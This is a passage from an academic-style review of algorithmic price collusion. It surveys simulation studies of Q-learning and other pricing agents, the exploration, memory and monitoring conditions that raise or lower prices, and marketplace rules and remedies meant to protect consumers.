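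The newcomer sees the last ten rounds of prices. It uses a network because a table covering ten rounds for two firms with 15 prices each would need more than $10^{23}$ states. It first watches the settled market and stores 4,000 observations in an offline buffer. It then starts setting prices and stores recent experience in a second buffer that holds 400. If its average profit falls below a threshold, it draws more often from the recent buffer, so a change in the incumbent's behaviour shifts learning towards current data.

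When rewarded with its own profit, the newcomer quickly learned to exploit an incumbent with a fixed policy. The experimenters then made the incumbent cut its price temporarily to just above the Nash price. The newcomer promptly lowered its own price and kept learning, whereas a tabular agent facing a permanent cut of this kind had lowered its price too little and lost most of its market share.

The pair also reached high prices quickly when the experimenters included the incumbent's market share in the newcomer's reward. This is weak evidence that learning about a rival causes collusion, because the reward changed as well. But the experiment does show that one firm can arrange collusion without persuading its competitor to adopt the same software or settings. *Beyond Human Intervention* cites a 2024 brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that competition law already covers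 agreements to share pretrained algorithms or settings. The newcomer needs no such agreement, and its rival may have little reason to object if both firms earn more.

Weis and colleagues (2026) study agents that infer in context, from the moves in the current game, what kind of co-player they face. A simple calculation for the standard duopoly illustrates how such inference could affect prices. Suppose an agent charges 1.925 and does not know whether its rival retaliates. If the rival never reacts, the agent can charge 1.66 for ever and earn a discounted total of 8.23, compared with 6.75 from cooperating. If the rival answers one cut with the Nash price for ever, the agent earns only 4.65. Testing the rival with a single cut is worthwhile only if the agent believes the chance that the rival never reacts is at least 59%.

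If the rival instead punishes for one round and then forgives, a failed test lowers the agent's discounted profit by only 0.035, so testing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is passive is at least about 2.3%. Agents that infer quickly would therefore tend to test forgiving rivals. If a rival did not react, they would keep undercutting it, and customers would pay less. If it retaliated, they would return to a price of 1.925 with good evidence that it punishes undercutting. Accurate inference would then make collusion more stable than it is between Q-learners whose expectations rest on a few visits to each state.

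## Exploration and what agents can observe

It is possible to work out how few visits a Q-learner's expectations rest on. Each agent's table in the standard duopoly has 3,375 entries. With the usual decay rate of $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, an agent picks its price at random in about $1/\beta$, or 250,000, rounds over the whole of training. To reach one particular entry purely by chance, both firms must have picked their last prices at random, and the agent must pick its current price at random too. All three choices are random in round $t$ with probability $e^{-3\beta t}$, so the expected number of visits is

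$$\frac{1}{3\beta}\times\frac{1}{3{,}375}\approx\frac{83{,}333}{3{,}375}\approx 25.$$

About 70% of these visits fall in the first 100,000 rounds, when the rival is still pricing at random at least two thirds of the time. The expected number of visits after round 500,000 is 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.15, 25 visits are enough to erase an entry's starting value, but the new value mostly reflects the rival's early behavior, which has since changed.

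Once two agents have settled on a price, they visit the states near it much more often. From round 500,000 on, an agent in a settled pair tries any given price cut about 2,250 times, so it learns fairly well what it would earn by making that cut once and then following its usual strategy. To try a cut followed by a second unusual price, the agent has to make two random choices in a row, and any particular pair comes up only about 10 times. This fits the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which single cuts usually lost money but almost every agent had a better plan that it never found.

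Chica and colleagues proved that agents can get stuck at a high price by accident if exploration stops too soon. If all the entries in an agent's table start at zero, then after one visit to a state, the only positive entry for that state is the one for the price the agent charged. The agent will charge that price again when it returns to the state, unless it explores.

### Evidence that poor exploration raises prices

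Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated an electricity market in which a few agents bought and sold stored power, knowing only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the cause.

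Abada and Lambin also looked for remedies. An early summary of the project, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, describes companies that each run a fleet of household batteries using Q-learning. Adding another player that aimed to maximise social surplus or minimise excess profit made no significant difference. It worked better to give each small generator its own independent algorithm, or to have a regulated participant, such as the grid operator, trade actively while the algorithms were still learning. The 2023 paper likewise concludes that a regulator may succeed by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening during learning. Both remedies need unusual powers over the market, and Abada and Lambin concede that they may be hard to implement.

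A later paper, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), supports part of this account. Its Q-learners' prices rose late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become small enough. A simpler learner that kept exploring at a fixed rate behaved differently, and the paper conjectures that this is because the Q-learners' exploration faded. But the Q-learners could also remember past prices and so retaliate, which could also explain the difference.

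But more exploration doesn't always mean lower prices. Calvano and colleagues studied a Cournot market, varying the learning rate and the rate at which exploration decayed over a 100-by-100 grid. The collusion index ranged from 65% to over 80%, and it tended to be higher when exploration decayed more slowly.

These results are compatible if the amount of exploration remaining at the end of training matters more than the total amount. When exploration decays slowly, agents have more time to find a profitable joint arrangement, and little exploration remains to disrupt it afterward. Exploration that never stops keeps disrupting the arrangement, and Bertrand and colleagues found that cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate was held constant at 20%. More exploration could therefore raise prices if it comes from a slower decay, but lower them if it comes from a constant rate.

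Randomness in learning can also help agents cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied Q-learners with one round of memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Low exploration, a small learning rate and patience all favoured cooperation, but chance fluctuations in learning had the largest effect, doubling the final rate of cooperation to as much as 80%. This can happen if a lucky run of joint cooperation is enough to move both agents out of permanent defection and an unlucky run seldom moves them back.

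Some mistakes are also too small for exploration to correct easily. In Frick's experiments, when punishment did not support high prices, the profitable deviations were typically worth hundredths of a percent. An agent would need very precise estimates to notice such a gain.

### Slow learners

The last ten visits to an entry account for 80% of its value at a learning rate of 0.15 but 22% at 0.025, so an agent with the lower rate responds more slowly when its rival's behavior changes.

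A firm may want its pricing algorithm to learn slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that each choose a learning rate once and then leave pricing to an algorithm. The algorithms have no memory and choose between a high and a low price. Each one shifts its probability of charging the high price in whichever direction raises current profit. Since the game is a prisoner's dilemma, both algorithms always end at the low price, and the firms care about the profit they earn before that happens.

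A firm's best learning rate depends on whether it gains more from undercutting a high-priced rival or a low-priced one. If the gain is larger against a high-priced rival, the firm always earns more by learning faster. If the gain is larger against a low-priced rival, a firm that cuts its price quickly also makes its rival cut sooner, and so loses a customer base it could have exploited for longer. Both firms may then choose moderate learning rates in equilibrium.

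In the paper's example, both firms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price. When the second firm's learning rate is 1, the first firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. If both use a rate of 1, they reach the competitive price after about 1.2 units of time, but the example's discount rate gives that period 70% of the weight in their total profit.

The two-price version of the standard duopoly belongs to the second case, because undercutting gains 0.03 against a high-priced rival and 0.10 against a low-priced one. The theorem also requires another condition on the payoffs, so these gains alone do not show that slow learning is an equilibrium there. The model also leaves out exploration and assumes that each algorithm knows which direction of change would raise its profit. Still, a regulator who approved an algorithm because it provably converges to competitive prices could leave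 customers paying high prices for most of the period that the firms care about.

### Patience when demand changes

Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that a lower discount factor weakens collusion in the standard game. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that when Q-learners could see whether demand was strong or weak, those with low discount factors cut prices in booms and raised them in downturns, while those with high discount factors did not. The agents learned this pattern only if they could remember past prices.

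Impatience has this effect because a boom makes undercutting more profitable today, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. In the grim-trigger calculation with a discount factor of 0.95, permanent punishment would deter the best price cut even if demand were more than 20 times its average. At 0.45, it no longer does once demand is about 25% above average. Firms that want to keep colluding through a larger boom must therefore lower their price, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. Making agents less patient might reduce average prices but still raise prices in downturns.

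### Hiding what rivals do

A firm can punish a rival only for what it can detect. In Calvano and colleagues' Cournot market, the price is 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus the firms' total output. If two firms each produce the collusive 75 units, the price is 140 or 160. If one secretly produces 95, the price is 120 or 140. A firm that sees 140 can't tell whether demand was weak or its rival cheated. If it punishes whenever it sees 140, it will often start price wars when its rival hasn't cheated, but otherwise a rival that cheats will go unpunished half the time.

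Calvano and colleagues measured how much this costs the colluding firms. Each agent chose among 15 output levels, with 1,000 sessions for every condition. Some agents saw both firms' last outputs, while others saw only the last market price:

| Agents observe | Index, constant demand | Index, random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

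Random demand reduced the index by 4.4 points when agents could see each other's outputs, and by 13.4 points when they could not. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to imperfect monitoring. With larger shocks, where demand took five values from 250 to 350, the same calculation gives about 18 points. Even then, the index was still 72%. That condition also allowed 27 output levels, so the second comparison is less controlled.

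The agents remembered only the last price, so they couldn't count how many rounds a price war had lasted. Even so, their price wars eased gradually. On average, the agents learned to raise output when the price fell, but by slightly less than would have kept the price down. The price therefore recovered a little each round, which made the next punishment milder.

Under constant demand, hiding the rival's output raised the index. An agent can then work out the rival's output from the price and its own output, though its table distinguishes situations only by price. That table has 435 entries instead of 3,375, so the agent visits each one more often during exploration. Calvano and colleagues suggest that better learning or simpler strategies may have helped coordination. A regulator who hid competitors' data in a market with constant demand could therefore increase collusion.

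Random costs should cause the same confusion as random demand if firms can't see each other's costs. A firm then can't tell whether a rival cut its price to win customers or because an input got cheaper.

### Longer and unequal memories

More memory lets an agent learn more complicated punishments, but it also multiplies the states that the agent has to explore. In the same Cournot market, with random demand and only the price observed, the effect looks like this. The visits come from the same calculation as before, averaged over all entries:

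| Past prices remembered | Table entries | Random visits per entry | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 555 | 150 | 76.3% |
| 2 | 20,535 | 2.4 | 75.7% |
| 3 | 759,795 | 0.05 | 64.5% |

Calvano and colleagues suspect that the larger table hinders learning, and learning did take longer. But fewer visits can't be the full explanation, because the number of visits fell by a factor of 60 between the first two rows while the index hardly changed. Settled agents use only a small part of their tables, so many of the missing visits may not matter.

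Extra data about customers can also hinder collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024) finds that giving competing algorithms more signals to base prices on reduces collusion and industry profit, even when some of the signals don't affect payoffs. One possible explanation is that more signals create more states, so the algorithms explore each state less.

Firms may also differ in how much they remember. Siegieda and Zawisza (2026) gave one Q-learner a memory of one period and its rival a memory of zero, one or two periods. Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* reanalyses these three set-ups with 1,000 runs each. Two firms sell identical products and take turns choosing one of seven prices from 0 to 1. The cheaper firm wins the whole market, and the monopoly price is 0.5. Training lasts 500,000 periods, and exploration falls to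 0.1% by the halfway point.

Unequal memory made prices more stable, although a mismatch might be expected to break up collusion. With equal memories, a minority of pairs settled on the monopoly price, and others settled on another high price. Some went through incomplete Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price and the process starts again. Unequal memory reduced or eliminated these cycles and increased the share of runs with fixed prices.

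A firm without memory has one preferred price whatever its rival does, so it can't follow a cycle of undercutting unless its estimates keep changing. It can't retaliate through its policy either. If it charged 0.5 and never adjusted, its rival could earn 0.222 by charging 0.333, compared with 0.125 from matching it. A stable price of 0.5 would then mean either that the rival had missed an easy gain or that the memoryless firm's continued learning had deterred it from undercutting.

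Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, study firms that do not all change their prices at the same time. When the agents take rivals' past prices into account, the effect of this timing on collusion depends on what information they receive.

### Volatile demand

In *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether demand shocks have the same effect in different markets. They used logit demand, linear demand, and a Hotelling market, in which customers are spread along a line between two sellers. Each firm's demand received its own hidden shock, part of which carried over to the next round. The shocks were small and long-lasting, large and brief, or large and long-lasting.

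Without shocks, pairs of identical agents had these collusion indices:

| Algorithm | Logit | Hotelling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Double DQN | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| DDPG | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Particle swarm | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Double DQN is a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values, and DDPG is an actor-critic method that can set any price in a range. Particle swarm is a search method that does not learn over time. Shocks reduced performance significantly in the logit market, had little effect in the Hotelling market and raised profits in the linear one. The algorithms' ranking changed little.

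The Q-learning figures are weak evidence of collusion. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, so each Q-table entry got about 0.65 random visits on average, and the agents were still pricing at random 22% of the time at the end. Their logit score of 0.36 is no higher than the 0.38 to 0.40 that other papers report for purely random pricing. The paper's written logit formula also multiplies price by 0.25 instead of dividing by 0.25, as the standard formula does, yet the paper uses the standard benchmarks of 1.473 and 1.925.

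The index is also hard to interpret in the linear market because monopoly profit there is only 2% above Nash profit, so small losses from erratic pricing can hide a large rise in prices. The Q-learners' average price was about halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. They scored 0.04, whereas two firms charging that average price in every round would have scored 0.75.

### Choosing a setting, and who pays for it

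A regulator could not rely on any of these settings to lower prices in every market. The effect of demand shocks also depends on how persistent they are. In Calvano and colleagues' Cournot market, the index was 76% with independent shocks but 87% when shocks had a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next, which was higher than with no shocks and full observation. A rule requiring agents to use noisy or restricted data would need testing in the market where it would apply.

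The visit counts apply only to tabular learners, because a neural network can also learn about prices it has never tried. The results on monitoring and unequal memory come from tabular Q-learners trained for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and *Algorithms in Power Markets* leaves neural networks to future research. Sravon and colleagues included neural networks, but only in short runs.

Long exploration is also expensive. *Beyond Human Intervention* criticizes studies for usually letting algorithms explore as much as they need and ignoring the economic cost, which makes collusive outcomes easier to reach. Chica and colleagues point out that real firms have limited budgets for exploration, so they may have to stop early. Firms may save money by exploring only near their current prices, but this risks pushing prices up. Baek and colleagues find that the starting conditions that lead to higher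 prices arise naturally when competitors' prices are clustered together.

Once a firm's software is running, occasional exploration costs little by itself. If its rival charges the Nash price, the firm earns 0.223 by charging the same price and 0.177 on average by picking a random price from the usual grid, so exploring in 10% of rounds would reduce its profit by about 2%. If the rival keeps charging 1.925, a random price earns more on average (0.379) than matching the rival (0.337), because nearly every price on the grid is lower than 1.925.

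Firms lose more if continued exploration stops collusion from lasting, since a fall from the monopoly price to the Nash price would cut each firm's profit by a third. A firm that wanted high prices would let its software explore widely at first and stop exploring once prices had risen. The standard schedule, in which exploration decays over time, already does this.

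## Training partners and market rules

A firm decides how its pricing software explores, but on an online marketplace, the operator may decide which rivals the software competes against while it learns. In September 2026, Arslan and colleagues registered and ran an experiment to test whether the operator's choice affects the prices agents learn.

### Fixed and reshuffled partners

Four agents play 16 copies of the standard duopoly at once, so each agent fills eight of the 32 seats. With fixed partners, A faces B in eight markets and C faces D in the other eight for the whole run. With reshuffled partners, the pairs change at random whenever an episode ends. An episode lasts 50 rounds on average, so the pairs change about 160 times in a run of 8,000 rounds.

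Each agent combines a Q-table with a small language model, but the table is weighted so heavily that the agent always chooses the table's highest-valued price once exploration is off. The agents therefore behave much like ordinary Q-learners. The table sorts each firm's last price into one of four bands, so there are only 21 states, with 33 possible prices in each.

The experiment also varies whether agents see their rival's last prices and whether they can send each other short messages. That makes eight conditions. Arslan and colleagues ran each one in five blocks, 40 runs in all, and every run with fixed partners has a counterpart that differs in the pairing. These are the average collusion indices over the eight checkpoints in training:

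| Condition | Fixed partner | Reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's prices visible, no messages | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Rival's prices visible, messages | 0.697 | 0.399 |
| Rival's prices hidden, no messages | 0.534 | 0.257 |
| Rival's prices hidden, messages | 0.523 | 0.209 |

Fixed partners raised the index by 0.27 on average, and the index was higher in all 20 pairs of runs. The experiment can't show whether communication matters, because the agents sent almost the same message whatever was happening in the market.

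Arslan and colleagues had registered their hypotheses, their statistical test and a copy of their code before the first of these runs. They chose some of their other analyses only after seeing data, so those deserve less confidence:

| Effect on the collusion index | Status | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners, averaged over training | Registered, primary | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
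| Fixed agents moved to a different partner | Registered | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Fixed partners, end of training, rival hidden | Post hoc | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Fixed partners, end of training, rival visible | Post hoc | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Fixed partners, plain Q-learners, 25 new blocks | Exploratory | +0.31 | 0.27 to 0.34 |

The replication with plain Q-learners removes the language model altogether, and the effect appeared in all 25 blocks.

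When agents can't see their rival's prices, a trained policy has no way to respond to a price cut. An agent that is still learning may change its table after losing profit, but it can't maintain a threat to punish price cuts. Fixed partners still settled at an average price of 1.66, compared with 1.58 for reshuffled partners. In 80% of the tests on fixed pairs, a price cut of four grid steps (about 0.09) would have raised an agent's profit immediately without a response from its rival. As with Han's rank-rule agents, an auditor would need to look for missed chances to undercut rather than for retaliation.

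Longer training changes the picture where rivals can see each other. Arslan and colleagues ran the Q-table part of their agent for a million rounds, without messages:

| Index after a million rounds | Fixed partner | Reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's prices visible | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Reshuffling keeps prices close to the Nash level when sellers can't see each other's prices, but merely delays high prices when they can. Hiding prices also shrinks the part of the table that agents use, so comparing the two rows doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

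### One partner or three

Reshuffling makes partnerships shorter and gives each agent more partners. A programming error helped separate these two effects. In one run of the plain Q-learners, the code paired agents separately in each market and then kept those pairings fixed, so each agent had about three permanent partners in different markets. Their index was 0.05 higher than that of fully reshuffled agents, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17, compared with 0.23 higher for agents with one permanent partner. Prices therefore seem to depend on how many partners an agent has at a time, although the interval is too wide to show that three permanent partners are equivalent to full reshuffling.

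Two other checks support this. With only two agents in the population, reshuffling can't change anyone's partner, and the effect vanished (−0.025, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.015). When each pair had a 25% chance of changing at the end of an episode, the index fell as far as under full reshuffling.

Spontaneous coupling would produce this pattern. In the cycle Banchio and Mantegazza describe, two agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time because both have just been through the same price war. An agent that learns from three partners at once will often return to a high price while one of them is still undercutting, earn little, and abandon it. Synchronous learners, which shouldn't couple, showed no rise with fixed partners.

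But Arslan and colleagues could not exclude a simpler explanation, that an agent with several partners may just learn the best reply to their average price. If the agents were coupled, partners' tables should grow more alike than those of agents that never meet, and they did. When rivals were hidden, however, plain Q-learners that had never met still showed about half as much similarity as partners did.

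### Correcting the forced-deviation test

Arslan and colleagues adapt the forced-deviation test so that it does not count ordinary best replies as punishment. They force one agent to charge four grid steps less than its rival. They then measure how much lower the rival's price is than in an undisturbed copy of the market, and add up the differences over the next 25 rounds to get a total, $E$. They calculate the same total, $E_{\text{static}}$, for an imaginary firm that always makes the best one-round reply to the deviating agent's actual prices.

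The corrected measure is

$$E_{\text{net}}=E-E_{\text{static}}.$$

In the condition with the strongest response, $E$ was 6.99, equivalent to a rival charging one grid step less for seven rounds. The imaginary firm accounted for 3.38 of that, leaving 3.61.

In 43% of tests, the rival could not have responded to the price cut, because the table sorts prices into bands and the rival cannot see a cut that stays within one band. In the remaining tests, ordinary best replies accounted for 40%, 50% and 32% of the apparent punishment in three of the four conditions with visible rivals, and for more than 100% in the fourth.

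A slow rival does not look like a punisher under this measure. Suppose the best reply is to charge two steps less for one round, and the rival instead charges one step less for two rounds. Both totals are 2, so $E_{\text{net}}$ is zero. More generally, if a rival's total response is $G$ times the static one, however it spreads that response over time,

$$E_{\text{net}}=(G-1)\,E_{\text{static}}.$$

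The proof assumes the rival reacts to the last price alone. A firm that reacts to an average of recent prices would need a different benchmark. The registered test therefore uses two benchmarks, one based on the last price and one on the last five, and requires both to agree.

That test of whether fixed partners increase net punishment was inconclusive. The estimate was 1.48 on the first benchmark, with an interval from −1.50 to 4.75. The researchers considered 4 the smallest important effect, and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting one that size. The correction can also miss real punishment, because a rival that punishes keeps the deviating agent's price low, which also increases $E_{\text{static}}$. Punishment may therefore still support some of the high prices among agents that see each other.

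### A learning rule that did not find collusion

Arslan and colleagues first trained a language model alone by policy gradient. It never learned to collude, so they added the Q-table. In a later run of 4,000 rounds, in three blocks with rivals visible, the language model alone had an index of 0.18 with a fixed partner and 0.11 with reshuffled partners. None of the 48 tested points met their criteria for collusion.

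Policy gradient also failed to reach collusive outcomes in all 265 final tests when a simple table replaced the language model, so the model was not the only obstacle. Q-learning did reach collusive outcomes with the same table.

An agent that can't discover collusion may still be able to maintain it. When the experimenters started policy-gradient agents in a collusive equilibrium, those that nearly always chose their preferred price maintained it in all 80 tests, while those that chose more randomly lost it. A firm could therefore train software by one method and run it with another, and testing only the second method would not reveal the risk. Proximal policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method, led to high prices in Frick's experiments, so the null result doesn't apply to all policy-gradient methods.

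### Software trained apart

Two competing firms would normally train their software separately. The stranger test showed that frozen agents from different training runs mostly fail to collude. Arslan and colleagues found the same among plain Q-learners with visible rivals. Against true strangers, agents trained with a fixed partner lost 0.28 on the index and agents trained with several partners lost 0.18, but the difference is too uncertain to show that training with several partners helps.

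Real software would keep learning after it met its competitor, and a firm could choose a version suited to strangers. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* studies this choice as a meta-game, in which a move is the selection of a trained policy and a learning rate. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, who designed it, trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting policies by how much they earned with their training partner and how much they earned against an opponent playing a best response:

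- Less colluding policies earned little with their training partner.
- Colluding policies did well with their partner, but a best-responding opponent could exploit them.
- Robustly colluding policies did well in both cases.

The experimenters then matched policies that had not trained together and let them play for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They used the average profits to build a payoff table for the choice of software, then looked for the table's Nash equilibria.

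When both firms had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to choose a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5, which gave a collusion index of about 0.70. Another equilibrium, which mixed colluding and robustly colluding policies, gave an index of about 0.50. Policies that had trained together had an index above 0.80 with little or no further learning.

This weakens the objection that collusion requires firms to coordinate their software in advance. Agents that have not trained together also start colluding sooner than in Calvano and colleagues' rematch, where it took tens of thousands of rounds. The high learning rate probably helps, because it lets an agent discard what it learned about its old partner within a few visits to a state.

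Starting values also affect collusion. In the main experiment, the designers rescaled each trained table so that its highest values matched the profits from collusion. An agent that earns less than its table predicts tries another price, similar to how agents move from defection to Pavlov in Bertrand and colleagues' work. Lower starting values reduced collusion and led firms to prefer robust policies. When firms could choose between the two scales, every strategy in the equilibrium used the lower one, so firms that fear exploitation may choose less collusive software even if no regulator requires it.

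Unequal costs had a larger effect. When one firm's unit cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost firm's equilibrium mix put 91% weight on a less colluding policy with very slow learning. The higher-cost firm chose colluding or robustly colluding policies, but collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues' agents had kept colluding despite a much larger cost gap, but their firms could not choose their software. Here the lower-cost firm could profit by choosing software that competes.

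These equilibria depend on the menu. Each firm also knows the other's costs, and nearly all the matches pair software of the same kind. The main exception involves upper confidence bound (UCB) learning, which picks the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. UCB learning guarantees low regret in simple single-agent problems. UCB policies colluded more with each other than Q-learners did, but an untrained Q-learner could exploit them, so it became part of the equilibrium when it was added to the menu.

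A competitor that exploits low-regret software will not necessarily lower prices, as the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied shows.

### One firm adopts first

Firms also rarely switch to learning software on the same day. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* starts with two firms that follow fixed rules and replaces one with a Q-learner. The other firm still sets its price by a rule $g(p)$, where $p$ is the learner's last price. Its price never exceeds $p$ and never falls when $p$ rises.

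A patient learner that has worked out the rule will settle at the price

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\;\pi\big(p,\,g(p)\big).$$

The learner's price can't be lower than the price $p_0$ that both firms charged before. If the learner went below $p_0$, its rival would match or undercut it, so the learner would earn at most what it would earn if both firms charged the lower price, which is less than it earned at $p_0$. Adoption therefore leaves both prices the same or higher.

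Xu ran 1,000 simulations for each of four rules, and every one ended at the predicted prices. Converted from positions on the price grid, they are:

| Rival's rule | Learner's price | Rival's price | Learner's index | Rival's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-round reply | 1.699 | 1.586 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Undercut by one grid step | 1.925 | 1.887 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Monopoly price if the learner charges it, otherwise Nash | 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
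| Match the learner, up to 1.661 | 1.661 | 1.661 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When a rival makes its best reply, the learner raises its own price because it has found that the rival will follow, not because the rival threatens it. The rival gains more than the learner, since it charges less and sells more.

When the second firm also adopts a Q-learner, the result depends on the rule that firm used before. If it had been making best replies, prices rise again and the first firm's index goes from about 0.2 to 0.9, while the second firm gains little. If it had been undercutting by one step, the switch leaves it worse off, lowering its own index by about 0.3.

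Xu compares such cases to a game of chicken, in which each firm wants the other to adopt. With the undercutting rule, the figures above imply that each firm adopts with a probability of about 74% in the mixed equilibrium, so customers would usually face at least one learning agent.

### Human sellers and a firm that refuses to collude

People learn differently from Q-learners, and they may distrust a machine's offer of high prices. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared markets of humans, markets of trained Q-learners and mixed markets. The Q-learners stopped learning before they met the human participants. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if its price was at most 4. Costs were zero, and the competitive price was 1.

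In markets with two firms, a pair of algorithms colluded more than two humans did, but replacing only one human left prices about the same. In markets with three firms, prices were more competitive with one algorithm than with three humans. With more algorithms, prices rose again and could exceed the all-human level, especially when the human sellers had little experience.

The most successful algorithms had learned Pavlov, and a simple calculation suggests one reason why it might work better with two firms than with three. Suppose Pavlov punishes a price cut with one round at the competitive price:

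| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when all charge 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Profit from undercutting at 3 | 180 | 180 |
| Profit when all charge 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Gain from undercutting | 60 | 100 |
| Discounted loss from one round of punishment | 85.5 | 57 |

One round of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable when there are two firms, but is too short to do so when there are three.

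The type of algorithm matters too. Werner cites an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which one of three firms used a tit-for-tat algorithm, and prices were higher than in markets with three humans. Telling participants whether they faced a computer made no difference.

A firm that never colludes limits what the others can gain from colluding. In a three-firm version of the standard pricing game, each firm earns 0.120 if all charge the Nash price of 1.37, and 0.250 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.00. If one firm always charges 1.37, the most profitable common price for the other two is about 1.51, and each earns only 0.131. The firm that refuses to collude earns 0.167, more than either of the others, so its owner could choose this strategy out of self-interest.

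This calculation assumes that the competitive firm never changes its price and can serve all the customers it attracts. A maverick works in this simple case, but it is not a dependable remedy, because a public-spirited player did not help in Abada and Lambin's electricity market.

### Rules that decide which seller customers see

A marketplace operator can make undercutting more rewarding by giving cheaper sellers more exposure. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest examined such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulated Q-learners.

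The basic rule is price-directed prominence. In a duopoly it can work like this:

1. Both sellers post their prices.
2. The platform shows customers only the cheaper product and picks at random if the prices are equal.
3. Customers buy that product or nothing.

The effect on customers depends on whether the sellers still collude. These are calculations for the standard duopoly, not results from the 2023 paper:

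| Products shown | Sellers' behaviour | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Collude | 1.925 | 0.327 |
| Both | Compete | 1.473 | 0.715 |
| Cheaper one only | Collude | 1.802 | 0.291 |
| Cheaper one only | Compete | About 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the rule breaks collusion, price falls almost to cost. If it doesn't, customers are worse off than with no rule, because they lose the choice between two products, which hurts them as much as a price rise of $\mu\ln 2$, or 0.173.

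The rule could well fail against patient sellers. Two colluding sellers that each appear half the time earn an average of 0.276 each per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the other appears every time and earns about 0.552, but the price war that follows leaves almost no profit for anyone. The rule therefore increases both the gain from undercutting and the severity of the punishment. Under a grim trigger, collusion holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with about 0.39 without the rule.

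The history-dependent version protects a seller that has cut its price. The seller shown in the last round keeps its place unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and a seller wins the place at a price of 1.30. To displace it, a rival would have to charge less than 1.00, which is below cost. The seller can therefore earn 0.283 in every later round, slightly more than the 0.276 it earned by colluding, and its rival can't punish it without selling at a loss.

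Each seller wants the protected place, so sellers may cut prices further to win it. The rule also makes it harder for them to take turns in the place and share the profits. Johnson and colleagues reported that their simulated algorithms could defeat simpler rules by taking turns, and that lowering prices might require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Mibuari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the rule itself. The platform is an agent that decides which offers to display, and the sellers' training is nested inside its own. The platform tries out a rule while simulated sellers learn to price under it. Once they have adapted, the platform receives a reward based on how well customers do, and adjusts the rule. The reward comes after the sellers adapt because a rule that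 works against inexperienced sellers may fail once they have learned to get round it. The learned rules kept consumer welfare high, including with some sellers whose behaviour or costs differed from those in training.

A learned rule depends on a simulator that resembles the real market, and sellers may struggle to understand why the platform hid their products. Price-directed prominence needs only the posted prices, while the history-dependent rule also needs a record of who was shown last.

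### Who controls the conditions, and what happens when they end

A platform can reshuffle sellers only if it assigns them to customers or markets. Two neighbouring petrol stations, for example, will keep competing with each other because of their location. Arslan and colleagues did not model what reshuffling would cost, and their markets had only two sellers each, so their result does not show that reshuffling would be a practical remedy.

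A platform may not want lower prices. In the standard duopoly with both products shown, moving from the monopoly price to the Nash price increases the number of sales by 29% but reduces total revenue by about 1%. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale would benefit from the change. A platform that takes a percentage of revenue would earn slightly less, and would lose about 30% of its income if a prominence rule pushed the price down to cost. These figures exclude any new customers that lower prices attract to the platform.

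Firms and their software vendors make most of the other decisions, including which policy to deploy, how fast it learns, and whether to adopt a learning algorithm at all. They can also change these decisions after a regulator has approved them.

Low prices may not last once a rule ends. After training, Sivachandran and Paleja measured prices without the prominence rules and found them above the Nash level. In a different setting, Xu found that when the second firm dropped its learning algorithm and went back to its old rule, prices returned to their level before the firm adopted the algorithm. The learner had adapted to the market it was in at the time.

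Two Q-learners might take longer to return to collusion if they had almost stopped exploring when the platform lifted the rule. They would keep charging low prices because they seldom tried anything else. But their owners could restart exploration with an ordinary software update, and the platform might not know.

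## Language-model agents

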